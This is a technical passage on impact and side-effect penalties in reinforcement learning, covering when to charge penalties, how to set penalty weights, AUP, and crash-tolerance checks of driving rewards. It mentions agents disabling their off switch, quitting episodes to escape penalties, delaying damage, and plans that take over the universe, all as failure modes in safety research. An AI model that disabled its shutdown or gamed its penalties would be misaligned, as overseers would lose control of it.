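An impact penalty can apply at every step, based on how far the world is from its baseline. A broken vase then adds to the total penalty at each step until the episode ends. If the vase counts for 0.5 per step and the episode has 20 steps, breaking it at step 8 adds $13 \times 0.5 = 6.5$ to the total, and breaking it at step 19 adds 1. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so breaking the vase adds 0.5 only once in either case.

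Repeated penalties suit harms that last, such as a trolley in front of a fire exit, because the agent can reduce its total penalty by moving the trolley sooner. For a broken vase, they give the agent a reason to delay the damage until late in the episode, or to end the episode early. With some baselines, they also encourage offsetting. In a task with no end, the discounted penalties for a permanent change of size $d$ sum to $d/(1-\gamma)$, or $100d$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who switches from a single penalty to one at every step therefore has to divide $\lambda$ by about 100 to keep the same total penalty for permanent damage.

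Krakovna and colleagues avoid the dependence on episode length in their method based on future tasks. Their agent receives an extra reward for still being able to complete other tasks later, and loses some of it when it breaks something. They interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so $1-\gamma$ is the probability that it stops and a new one begins. They weight the extra reward by $1-\gamma$ at each ordinary step and by 1 in the final state. If the agent breaks a vase at step $k$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, the total weight on the loss is

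$$(1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\right) + \gamma^T = \gamma^k$$

$T$ has dropped out, so the agent cannot reduce the loss by finishing sooner. In small simulated worlds, the exact version of this method caused no side effects in any test it could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. A version that approximated the values with a neural network averaged about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. The experiments did not compare ways of weighting the steps, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

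### Charging only for the final state

In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied what they call distance-impact penalties, which are based on a measure of the distance between states. They proved that the size of such a penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

A simple way to get this property is to penalize the agent whenever it moves the world further from the starting state and reverse the penalty whenever it brings the world closer. If $d(s_t)$ is the distance from the starting state, the penalty at each step is $d(s_{t+1}) - d(s_t)$. A robot might receive a penalty of 1 for opening a door and get 1 back for closing it. Without discounting, the penalties over the episode add up to the final distance, as with the running total, except that the total can now go down. The agent also gets immediate feedback that opening the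 door is penalized, which a single penalty at the end would not provide.

This construction resembles reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards along the way to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Shaping rewards usually cancel out completely by the end of the episode. Here the final distance remains in the total, so the penalty can change which final state the agent prefers.

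Griffin and colleagues extended results about reward shaping to study how much an agent's behaviour depends on the choice of penalty. They proved necessary and sufficient conditions for a misspecification to leave the best policy unchanged, and gave error bounds for optimal policies. The simplest bound of this kind applies when two distance measures never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in any final state. The best policy under the first measure is then at most $2\lambda\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy under the second, when both policies are scored using the second. For $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is at most 0.1. If the agent were instead penalised for the distance at each of 20 steps, the same error could cause a loss up to 20 times as large.

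In a range of gridworlds, these penalties prevented side effects and still let the agents complete their tasks. They also work with model-free algorithms, which learn directly from experience without needing a simulation of the world.

A penalty that depends only on the final state does not cover anything the agent undoes before the episode ends. An agent could block a fire exit for an hour and clear it in the last minute, or cut off a hospital's electricity and restore it, without penalty. If the distance measure treats a replacement as equal to the original, the agent could also break a family heirloom and buy a similar one without penalty. Harm that occurs after the episode also goes unpenalized, such as when a vase is still intact on a moving conveyor belt at the last step but later falls off and breaks.

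### Delayed effects

Stepwise penalties have their own timing problem. In the earlier example, AUP heavily penalized the robot arm for disabling its off switch because one step of inaction would have led to shutdown. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that has two steps in which to disable the switch. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on.

Disabling the switch immediately is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ for this goal, which is 250 at the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. Doing nothing for one step is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1. Comparing with shutdown, which is worth 0, would give a penalty of 250. Dividing by SCALE reduces the penalty of 1 to about 0.004, far too little to deter an agent from disabling the switch for a task reward of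 1.

Their remedy is a rollout, a simulation of the next several steps. In one branch, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The agent then compares its auxiliary values at the ends of the two branches. The penalty is large because the agent is still on in the first branch and off in the second.

Turner and colleagues tested this with planning agents that looked nine steps ahead. AUP with rollouts left the switch alone and passed four other tests, for harms such as bumping into a person. The version without a model passed those four but failed the switch test. Rollout length made little difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events.

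But these planning agents had perfect models of their tiny worlds. A real robot would have to learn a model, and the penalty at the time of the action would leave out any harm that the model failed to predict. The agent also has to run the simulation for every action it considers. A comparison made at step nine also leaves out later harm, such as a vase that falls at step ten.

Krakovna and colleagues address this last problem by comparing the two branches at every future step. The value they compare is

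$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

where $V$ is the value for one auxiliary goal and $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing. If an action destroys something permanently after a delay of $k$ steps, the penalty is $\gamma^k$ times what it would be for immediate destruction. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that breaks two steps later still counts for 98 per cent. Their shortcut for calculating the infinite sum assumes that actions have certain outcomes. This did not hold in the off-switch test, so they have no result there for the stepwise baseline.

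### Discounting late harms

The factor $\gamma^k$ also applies to ordinary penalties. Suppose an action leads to a penalty of 10 after 200 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces this penalty to 1.34, so the agent will accept the harm for an immediate reward of 1.5. Discounting a task reward makes sense because people usually want the task done soon, but a patient's liver failure is no less harmful because it happens next year.

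If the designer can predict the harm, they can apply the full penalty when the agent acts. Otherwise, they can set the discount factor for penalties closer to 1 than the one for rewards, although this makes learning slower and noisier. A penalty on the final state has a related problem, because the agent can shrink it by prolonging the episode. A final penalty of 0.5 is discounted to 0.41 after 20 steps and 0.07 after 200.

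Discounting also distorts limits on how often an agent may do something dangerous. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts such a limit into a limit on the discounted total. If an episode has $N$ steps and dangerous actions may make up a share $d_{\text{rate}}$ of them, the discounted limit is

$$d = d_{\text{rate}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} \approx \frac{d_{\text{rate}}}{1-\gamma}$$

The approximation holds for long episodes. For a limit of one dangerous action in ten and a discount factor of 0.99, it gives $0.1/0.01 = 10$.

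The formula assumes that dangerous actions occur evenly throughout the episode, but an agent may learn to time them differently. For an episode of 100 steps in which the designer wants no more than ten dangerous actions, the exact formula gives a limit of 6.34. With that limit, an agent can take only six dangerous actions if it takes them all at the beginning, but 15 if it saves them for the end.

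### When quitting pays

A penalty at every step also gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for finishing, takes eight steps and has a penalty of 0.2 per step. Ignoring discounting, an agent that finishes gets a total of $1 - 8 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. It does better to end the episode at once and get 0, like the untrained legged robots that learned to fall over. An agent that starts four steps from the goal gets a total of 0.2 by finishing, so it carries on. Under the same reward, whether the agent finishes therefore depends on where it starts, and a designer who tests only short tasks may never see the problem.

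A penalty on time has a different effect from the inaction trap, in which the agent avoids a penalty on movement by standing still. The time penalty is the same whether the agent works or stands still, so the agent can avoid further penalty only by ending the episode.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analyses an idealised agent that knows its environment and always maximises its expected reward. After the agent ceases to exist, it receives no reward, which is equivalent to receiving 0 forever. Ceasing to exist is therefore the worst possible outcome if all other rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the designer subtracts 1 from each of those rewards, so that they lie between −1 and 0, it becomes the best outcome. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would not change the best policy. The paper suggests that designers could use this effect as a tripwire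 that makes an agent shut itself down when it reaches a dangerous level of intelligence.

Trained agents behave much as this theory predicts. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), the task was to keep a pendulum upright, and the episode ended if it tipped too far. When each step carried a penalty, ending the episode early created a false optimum in which the controller drove the pendulum out of bounds to stop the penalties. The paper says earlier work had not emphasised this danger enough.

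The opposite problem arises when every step has a positive reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. With positive rewards, the agents never learned the tasks and kept going until time ran out. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a task with several possible endings, they shortened episodes but lowered the success rate.

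That distinction explains why step penalties can still be a good idea. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, trained agents to walk along a chain of 60 states to a goal at the far end. The agents learned much faster with a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else than with the goal reward alone. Even a perfect walk earns about −58 before discounting, but the agent can't quit early because reaching the goal is the only way to end the penalties. The penalty helps because an agent whose value estimates start at zero learns to avoid moves it has already tried, and so explores new ones. With the goal reward alone, it wanders at random until it reaches the goal.

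If the agent can end the task without succeeding, the designer can penalize it for doing so. In the eight-step task, a penalty of more than 0.6 would be enough, though longer tasks need a larger one. The designer can instead add an alive bonus, a reward for every step that the agent keeps going. A bonus of 0.2 exactly cancels the per-step penalty. A bonus of 0.3 is too large, because an agent that continues for 100 steps without finishing earns 10, whereas one that finishes in eight earns 1.8.

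As a third remedy, the pendulum paper suggests converting each step's cost into a reward that shrinks exponentially from 1 towards 0 as the cost grows. Like the legged-robot rewards, this reward is never negative, so the agent has no reason to end the episode early, and the designer has no bonus to tune. In the paper's tests, though, it made optimisation less efficient. If completing the task ends the episode, the designer must also make success worth more than the rewards the agent gives up by finishing.

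Before training, a designer can check whether the learning algorithm itself is biased toward ending or prolonging episodes. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test with three states, in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. In one version every reward is 1, so the agent should continue, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should stop. An algorithm that does well on only one version has this bias, often because its code wrongly gives final states a value of zero.

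### Choosing when to charge

The designer can choose by asking whether spreading the action out would reduce the harm, and whether undoing the action would erase it.

| Nature of the harm | Charge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each action does separate harm | At each step, adjusted for step length | Motor heat |
| Harm builds up and splitting doesn't help | For the increase in cost of the running total | Deleted files |
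| Harm continues until someone reverses the change | For the current departure, at every step | A blocked fire exit |
| Only the result matters | For the final state | Furniture moved during cleaning |

If a harm fits two rows, the designer can add the penalties together. A cleaning robot might lose reward for furniture it leaves out of place and for every minute it blocks a door. If harm may appear after the episode ends, the penalty should include a forecast of it.

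None of these penalties can rule out a harm that must never happen, and neither can a limit on an episode's total. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) points out that safe steps can cancel out an unsafe one under such a limit. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.3 per step. Three steps at 0 and one at 0.9 average 0.225, which is within the limit, even though the last step's cost is three times the limit. The paper instead applies the limit to each step and counts only the excess, so the last step counts as a violation of 0.6 however safe the others were.

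## Setting the penalty weight before training

The penalty weight $\lambda$ acts as a price on the cost term. Suppose an action adds $u$ to the task return compared with doing nothing, and its total penalty is $c$. The agent refuses it when $u - \lambda c$ is negative, which means when

$$\lambda > \frac{u}{c}$$

In the robot arm example, we can treat the scaled penalties of 0.7 for pushing through the vase and 0.1 for going round it as penalties for the whole route. On task reward alone, the routes are worth 0.860 and 0.843 respectively. The arm would do nothing rather than push through at any weight above $0.860/0.7 = 1.2$, and do nothing rather than go round at any weight above 8.4. A much smaller weight is enough to save the vase, because the arm can take the detour instead of doing nothing. It switches to the detour once the extra penalty for pushing through outweighs the extra reward,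 at $\lambda = 0.017/0.6$, or about 0.03.

The arm breaks the vase at weights below 0.03 and does nothing at weights above 8.4. The range between them is wide because the detour adds only two steps. If a wall blocked the detour, the arm would break the vase at any weight below 1.2 and do nothing above it, so no weight would make it deliver the box without breaking the vase.

### A hard limit or a price

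Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP, extended this reasoning to an agent with many plans. Each plan has a utility $u$, its score on the goal as written, and an impact $I$. The designer can set a hard limit, so that the agent picks the plan with the highest utility among those with impact of at most $R$. Or the designer can scale the penalty, so that the agent maximises

$$u - \frac{I}{R}$$

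Here $R$ is an exchange rate and $\lambda = 1/R$. In reinforcement learning, $u$ would be a policy's discounted task return and $I$ its total discounted penalty. Raising $R$ makes either rule less strict.

Turner's example uses paid jobs, with dollars as the utility and hours as the impact. Mowing the lawn pays 20 dollars for one hour, delivering newspapers pays 45 dollars for four hours, and tending the garden pays 15 dollars for one hour. The table gives each job's pay minus the value of the time it takes.

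| Value of an hour | Lawn | Newspapers | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$25 | −5 | −55 | −10 | Nothing |
| \$11.25 | 8.75 | 0 | 3.75 | Lawn |
| \$8.33 | 11.67 | 11.67 | 6.67 | Lawn or newspapers |
| \$5 | 15 | 25 | 10 | Newspapers |

The newspaper round pays 25 dollars more than mowing the lawn but takes three hours longer, so it becomes the better choice when an hour is valued at 8.33 dollars, an exchange rate of 3/25 hour per dollar. This threshold is lower than the round's average pay of 11.25 dollars an hour because someone who turns down the round can still mow the lawn. The garden is never the best choice, because the lawn pays more for the same time.

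In general, plan $b$ overtakes a less useful and less disruptive plan $a$ when

$$R > \frac{I(b) - I(a)}{u(b) - u(a)}$$

When $R$ is small enough, the agent picks a plan with the least possible impact, usually doing nothing. When $R$ is large enough, it picks the plan with the highest utility, whatever the impact. In between, each further gain in utility requires more impact per unit of utility than the last.

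A reader of Turner's essay suggested a shorter argument than the essay's proof. For a fixed plan, the net score is a straight line in $\lambda$. Two different lines cross at most once, so if one plan overtakes another as $R$ rises, it stays ahead of that plan at all higher values of $R$.

Turner prefers the scaled penalty partly because it tends to delay catastrophic plans. Suppose a good plan has a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10. With a hard limit, the agent chooses the good plan from $R = 1$ and the catastrophe from $R = 10$, a tenfold gap. With a scaled penalty, it chooses the good plan from $R = 1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ and the catastrophe from $R = 9/0.3 = 30$, a 21-fold gap. But this advantage depends on the good plan being fairly useful. If its utility were 0.05, the scaled penalty would make it worse than doing nothing until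 $R = 20$, and the agent would already choose the catastrophe from $R = 10$, while the hard limit would still leave a tenfold gap.

Another reader objected that an agent might find a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$, which would probably involve taking over the universe. A scaled penalty would allow this plan, so the reader preferred a hard limit. Turner replied that his utility lies between 0 and 1, like the bounded goal that Armstrong and Levinstein recommended, so the agent won't choose a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ until $R$ is at least $10^{50}$. He granted that the safety condition is simpler for hard limits, but said there were good theoretical reasons against them besides the difficulty of computing them.

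### Leaving room before the first catastrophe

A designer who raises $R$ in steps needs a gap between the value at which the agent starts to do something useful and the value at which it might do something terrible. Turner calls a set of plans $\alpha$-buffered if catastrophic plans cannot become the best choice until $R$ is at least $1+\alpha$ times the value by which some satisfactory plan has become the best choice.

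Suppose that no reasonable plan has an impact above 1 and no catastrophe has an impact below 10. The best reasonable plan has a utility 0.3 higher than the worst plan the designer would accept. It therefore beats any unacceptably poor plan by $R = 1/0.3 = 3.3$, since it gains at least 0.3 and adds at most 1 to the impact. A catastrophe gains at most 1 over doing nothing and adds at least 10, so the agent can't choose one before $R = 10$. That is three times 3.3, for a buffer of 2. The general condition is

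$$\frac{I_{\text{catastrophe}}}{I_{\text{reasonable}}} \ \ge\ \frac{1+\alpha}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $I_{\text{catastrophe}}$ is the smallest impact of any catastrophe, $I_{\text{reasonable}}$ is the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and both utilities belong to reasonable plans.

The designer can get a better bound by using the fact that the agent already has a satisfactory plan when the catastrophe competes with it. If the worst acceptable plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophe gains at most 0.6 and adds at least 9 to the impact. It has to wait until $R = 15$, which is 4.5 times 3.3. (Turner calls this a buffer of 4.5, but by his own definition it is 3.5.)

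The designer needs only two impacts and two utilities to set the weight, and doesn't have to list every plan or know how badly the written goal overrates a catastrophe. But these numbers are guesses, and the guess about catastrophes depends on the impact measure giving them high scores. Turner admits that the reasoning about the ratio would be informal, but argues that it would at least be about the right quantity.

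The cap on the scaled AUP penalty makes the condition hard to meet. Total destruction has a penalty of only 1, so a tenfold ratio would require every reasonable plan to have a penalty of at most 0.1, which is exactly the detour's penalty.

### Starting strict and loosening

Turner's procedure starts with a very small $R$, or equivalently a very high $\lambda$, and raises $R$ slowly until the agent does the job well enough. If catastrophic plans require a sufficiently larger $R$ than satisfactory ones, the designer reaches a satisfactory plan before any catastrophe.

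He gives readers an exercise in which a team has proved a buffer of 1 and plans to start at $R = 1$. The plan is flawed because a buffer is relative, so $R = 1$ isn't guaranteed to be below the first catastrophe. He suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip and raising $R$ by that amount each time. This amount is much like the impact unit in his earlier post.

Steps of one paperclip may be slower than necessary. If a paperclip has an impact of 0.001 in the example above, the designer might need about 3,300 training runs to reach 3.3. A buffer of 2 means that $R$ can safely double each time, which takes it from 0.001 to 4.1 in 12 runs, past 3.3 and well short of 10. Doubling is safe only if the estimate of the buffer is right, so a designer who doubts that estimate should use smaller steps.

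### Penalties large enough to prevent failure

Sometimes the harm is a definite failure, such as a robot falling down the stairs, and the designer wants the agent to avoid it whenever it can. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty is enough to achieve this under certain conditions.

They divide the states into two groups. From a viable state, some policy avoids failure forever. From a doomed state, the agent will fail whatever it does, like a robot already tipping over the top step. Their main assumption is that a doomed agent fails within at most $T$ steps. They also assume that actions have certain outcomes and that rewards have upper and lower limits. Any penalty $p$ greater than

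$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\, r_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]$$

then makes every optimal policy safe, and also the best of the safe policies at the original task. The first term in the bracket is the most the agent could earn while doomed, with $r_{\text{doomed}}$ as the highest reward per step. The second compares the highest reward for a step that doesn't lead to a viable state with the lowest reward for one that does. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state when the agent behaves safely. The factor $1/\gamma^T$ compensates for discounting, since the penalty may arrive $T$ steps after the mistake.

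Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with $r_{\text{doomed}} = r_{\text{out}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{in}} = V_{\min} = 0$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Steps to failure $T$ | Sufficient penalty $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 68 |

An agent with a low discount factor needs a very large penalty when failure takes many steps to occur. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the sufficient penalty by a factor of about 30, so a designer may do better to raise the discount factor than the penalty.

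Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. A larger one does no harm in theory, because a safe agent never receives it, but they warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems in practice. The designer often can't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty.

The guarantee also depends on the designer wanting no avoidable failures. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The designer would accept the risky action 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty below 10 the agent always takes it, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same value, including failing every time, so no penalty reliably produces the 10 per cent the designer wanted.

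Agents that earn a bonus for randomness are another exception. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty brings such an agent as close to safety as the designer likes, but the exact result for ordinary agents doesn't hold, because the bonus keeps the probability of every action above zero. For example, if one of two actions is worth 5 points less than the other and the temperature is 1, the agent still picks the worse action about 0.7 per cent of the time.

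### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that works whatever the task reward is. Their setting has no discounting, and every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. Their Minmax penalty is the reward

$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

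$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards per step. $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any state and under any policy that eventually ends it. $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 if the agent fully controls the result and approaches 0 as the result depends more on chance.

In their example, an agent loses 1 point per step. The goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that ends the episode is one step away. When each action always has the same outcome, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, so the formula gives $(-1-0) \times 2/1 = -2$. That is correct, because the agent loses 2 points on the way to the goal. If the agent lost only 1 point for entering the unsafe state, it would go there to end the episode sooner. If chance reduced $C$ to 0.5 and left $D$ unchanged, the formula would give −4.

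A penalty milder than the formula's can make the optimal policy unsafe for some task rewards, but it doesn't do so for all of them, contrary to what Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim. Suppose task rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent is one step from a goal worth 1 and one step from a hole. The formula gives −1 for the hole, but the agent would choose the goal even if the hole gave a reward of 0. The possibility of failure is still a good reason for caution if the task reward might change.

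$D$ and $C$ are hard to measure, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values it has predicted. In a simulated robot navigation task, three existing algorithms continued to collide often, while an agent with the estimated penalty collided far less but earned a lower return. In a small grid with a lava square, the researchers also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The method covers only failures that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a vase or hits a child.

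### Bounds for a task with several costs

Many rewards combine a failure penalty with an ordinary action cost, and the designer has to set both weights. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on these weights in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, for a system without random disturbances in which the episode ends at the goal or at a collision. If reaching the goal earns $\alpha$, the collision penalty must exceed $\alpha$, so that an agent gains nothing by colliding on the step in which it reaches the goal. The weight on the action cost must be less than $\alpha/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest total cost that a policy satisfying the constraints incurs, so that the weighted cost of the whole trip stays below the reward for completing it.

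The bounds were tested on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks in as few moves as possible. The goal reward was 10, the collision penalty 10.5 and the penalty per move 0.12. With a tenth of that collision penalty, the agents collided more. With ten times the collision penalty, they still avoided collisions but used more moves. With ten times the penalty per move, they more often failed to cover the landmarks. At 1.2 per move, the penalties for nine moves add up to 10.8, which is more than the goal reward.

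When the aim was to finish as fast as possible, a collision penalty ten times the recommended 12.5 slowed the agents down and made them fail more often. The theory allows penalties this large, so the harm must come from training. These results come from three training runs per setting in one small environment. Ni and colleagues also have to solve simpler versions of the task to obtain the bounds, so setting the weights takes extra work.

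### How much driving is worth a crash

A designer can check a reward before training an agent by calculating which outcomes earn more reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this check to published rewards for self-driving cars. It compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Everyone would agree that the crash is the worst outcome.

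Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simple example of a reward that favours crashing. A car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress, then loses 1 point for crashing. The drive totals 3 points, while staying parked earns 0. Of nine published rewards that allowed the comparison, seven also scored crashing higher than staying parked.

For a reward that gets the order right, the designer can calculate how many crashes it tolerates. Let $G$ be the total reward for each outcome. The indifference point is the probability of success $p$ at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

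$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

At this point, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for each crash and drives half a trip before the crash itself. Multiplying the total by the length of a trip gives the distance per crash:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

Knox and colleagues work through a case in which $p$ is 0.25 and a trip is 1 km. The car completes one trip for every three crashes, so it drives $0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83$ km per crash. Under this reward, driving more than 0.83 km per crash would score higher than leaving the car parked.

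Even a penalty that looks severe can allow a lot of crashes. One of Knox's examples gives 10 points for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still earns an average of 4 points per trip. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success is $p = 5/6$, or one crash per 5.5 trip lengths driven. For trips of 10 km, that is a crash every 55 km.

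The formula also works backwards. If staying parked earns 0 and success earns $g$, the crash penalty that makes the car indifferent at $K$ km per crash on trips of length $L$ is

$$P = g\left(\frac{K}{L} - 0.5\right)$$

The designer in this example would need a penalty of about 500,000, instead of 50, to require 500,000 km per crash. Knox warns that reward clipping would undo this choice, because it would shrink even a penalty of a million to −1.

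Knox plots the two rewards that passed the first check against estimated crash rates of American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, and classes the result as undesired risk tolerance. One reward in his survey, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. If we ignore the small penalty per step, an agent that crashes once for every ten successful crossings breaks even.

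A trained car may drive more safely than the indifference point requires, because each crash lowers its return. But if every policy the car can learn crashes often, the designer can use the indifference point to check whether staying parked would earn a higher return than driving.

### Removing a toxicity penalty from a dose trial

Training the same agent with and without the penalty makes the weight's effect easy to measure. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) did this for simulated cancer trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. After each group of three patients, the agent lowers the dose, keeps it or raises it. It can also stop the trial if even the lowest dose seems unsafe. If the trial is completed, a fixed statistical rule recommends a dose from the data.

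A correct result earns 1 point and a wrong recommendation loses 1. Each dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect severe enough to restrict the dose, subtracts $\lambda$. Yuan compared $\lambda = 0.05$ with $\lambda = 0$, using two learning rates and five training runs for each, and tested the agents on 5,000 simulated trials. The ranges below span the averages for the two learning rates, and for four conventional trial designs that used the same final rule.

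| | Penalty of 0.05 | No penalty | Conventional designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct selection | 56.1–56.8% | 59.5–60.5% | 58.8–59.6% |
| Toxic events per trial | 6.5–7.0 | 9.1–9.8 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Patients given unsafe doses | 17.7–19.1% | 31.6–35.8% | 27.1–29.3% |
| Trials wrongly stopped early | 2.1–3.5% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–0.8% |

The penalty reduced toxic events by roughly a quarter to a third and lowered the rate of correct dose selection by about 3.5 percentage points. It also made the agent more likely to abandon a trial that had an acceptable dose, which is a mild form of the inaction trap.

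Turning a wrong recommendation into a right one is worth 2 points, so at $\lambda = 0.05$ the penalty for 40 toxic events equals that gain. The agents without a penalty gained about 0.07 points from better selection and caused two to three more toxic events per trial, so the more cautious agents earn more total reward once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 0.02 to 0.035. Doctors and patients should decide whether a toxic event warrants a penalty that large. Yuan says that the penalty should come from an explicit safety or utility criterion, not from whichever value gives the best total reward.

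The penalized agents also became more cautious relative to the conventional designs as the number of possible doses grew from four to ten. One likely reason is that the trials had six patients per dose level. If a quarter of patients have a toxic event, the penalties add up to 0.3 points in a trial of 24 patients and 0.75 in a trial of 60, while the reward for a correct answer stays at 1. Dividing the penalty by the number of patients would keep the balance between penalty and reward constant. Yuan tested only one non-zero weight, and only in simulation, so the results don't show how quickly safety improves as the penalty rises.

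### Tuning by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Reward values tuned this way may suit only one learning algorithm and its settings, and fail when someone changes them.

Booth and colleagues studied this in a small grid where an agent should spend as much time as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They generated 5,196 such rewards and measured how long the resulting agents went without hunger. Some rewards did well at one discount factor or learning rate and badly at another, and the performance rankings of the rewards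 were largely uncorrelated between settings.

They then asked 30 experts to design a reward for this grid and choose the algorithm and settings. 68 per cent produced a reward overfitted to the algorithm and settings they chose, and 53 per cent produced one whose best policy was not the intended one. The experts tended to score how good each situation was by itself, whereas the agent adds up the scores over the whole episode. For example, if an agent that isn't thirsty earns as much when hungry as when fed, its best policy is to stay by the water and drink, even though a small bonus for not being thirsty seems sensible by itself.

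Turner's loosening procedure is also trial and error, but it adjusts only the penalty weight, starting from a strict value and only loosening it. It assumes that the agent finds the best plan at every weight. A poorly trained agent may miss a catastrophic plan that already has the highest score, so the designer sees nothing wrong and keeps loosening the penalty. A better algorithm, trained later with the same weight, could then find that plan. A designer who changes the algorithm, the discount factor or the length of training should therefore return to a strict weight and loosen it again.

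## Adjusting the weight from measured costs

A designer may know how much of a cost is acceptable without knowing how heavily to penalize it. For example, the designer of a walking robot might not know how much reward to subtract for each unit of torque, but know that the motors wear out early if average torque stays above 25 per cent of the maximum. The designer can set this limit as a budget and let the training program search for a penalty weight $\lambda$ that keeps average torque within it.

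### From a budget to a weight

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected task return under policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ the average cost and $d$ the budget. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. It resembles Turner's hard limit on impact, except that the limit applies to an average. The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit back into a price, using the function

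$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

in which $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the policy that maximises $L$ is the one that maximises the ordinary penalised reward.

The training program looks for the $\lambda$, zero or above, that makes the agent's best $L$ as low as possible. If a policy goes over budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers its $L$ without limit, so such a policy can't remain the best one as long as some other policy stays within budget. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$. A small step downhill, with step size $\eta$, is therefore

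$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The weight rises when the measured cost is over budget and falls when it is under.

In this example, an action of size $x$ has a benefit of $4\sqrt{x}$ and a cost of $x$, and the budget is 4. For a given $\lambda$, the best size is $4/\lambda^2$. In the table, $\lambda$ starts at 0.8, $\eta$ is 0.05, and the agent is assumed to find its best action before each update.

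| Update | $\lambda$ before | Measured cost | Over budget by | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 6.25 | 2.25 | +0.113 |
| 2 | 0.913 | 4.80 | 0.80 | +0.040 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 4.41 | 0.41 | +0.020 |

After the third update, $\lambda$ is 0.973, and further updates bring it close to 1, where the best size is 4. If $\lambda$ had started at 1.2, the cost would have been 2.78 and the first update would have lowered $\lambda$ to 1.14.

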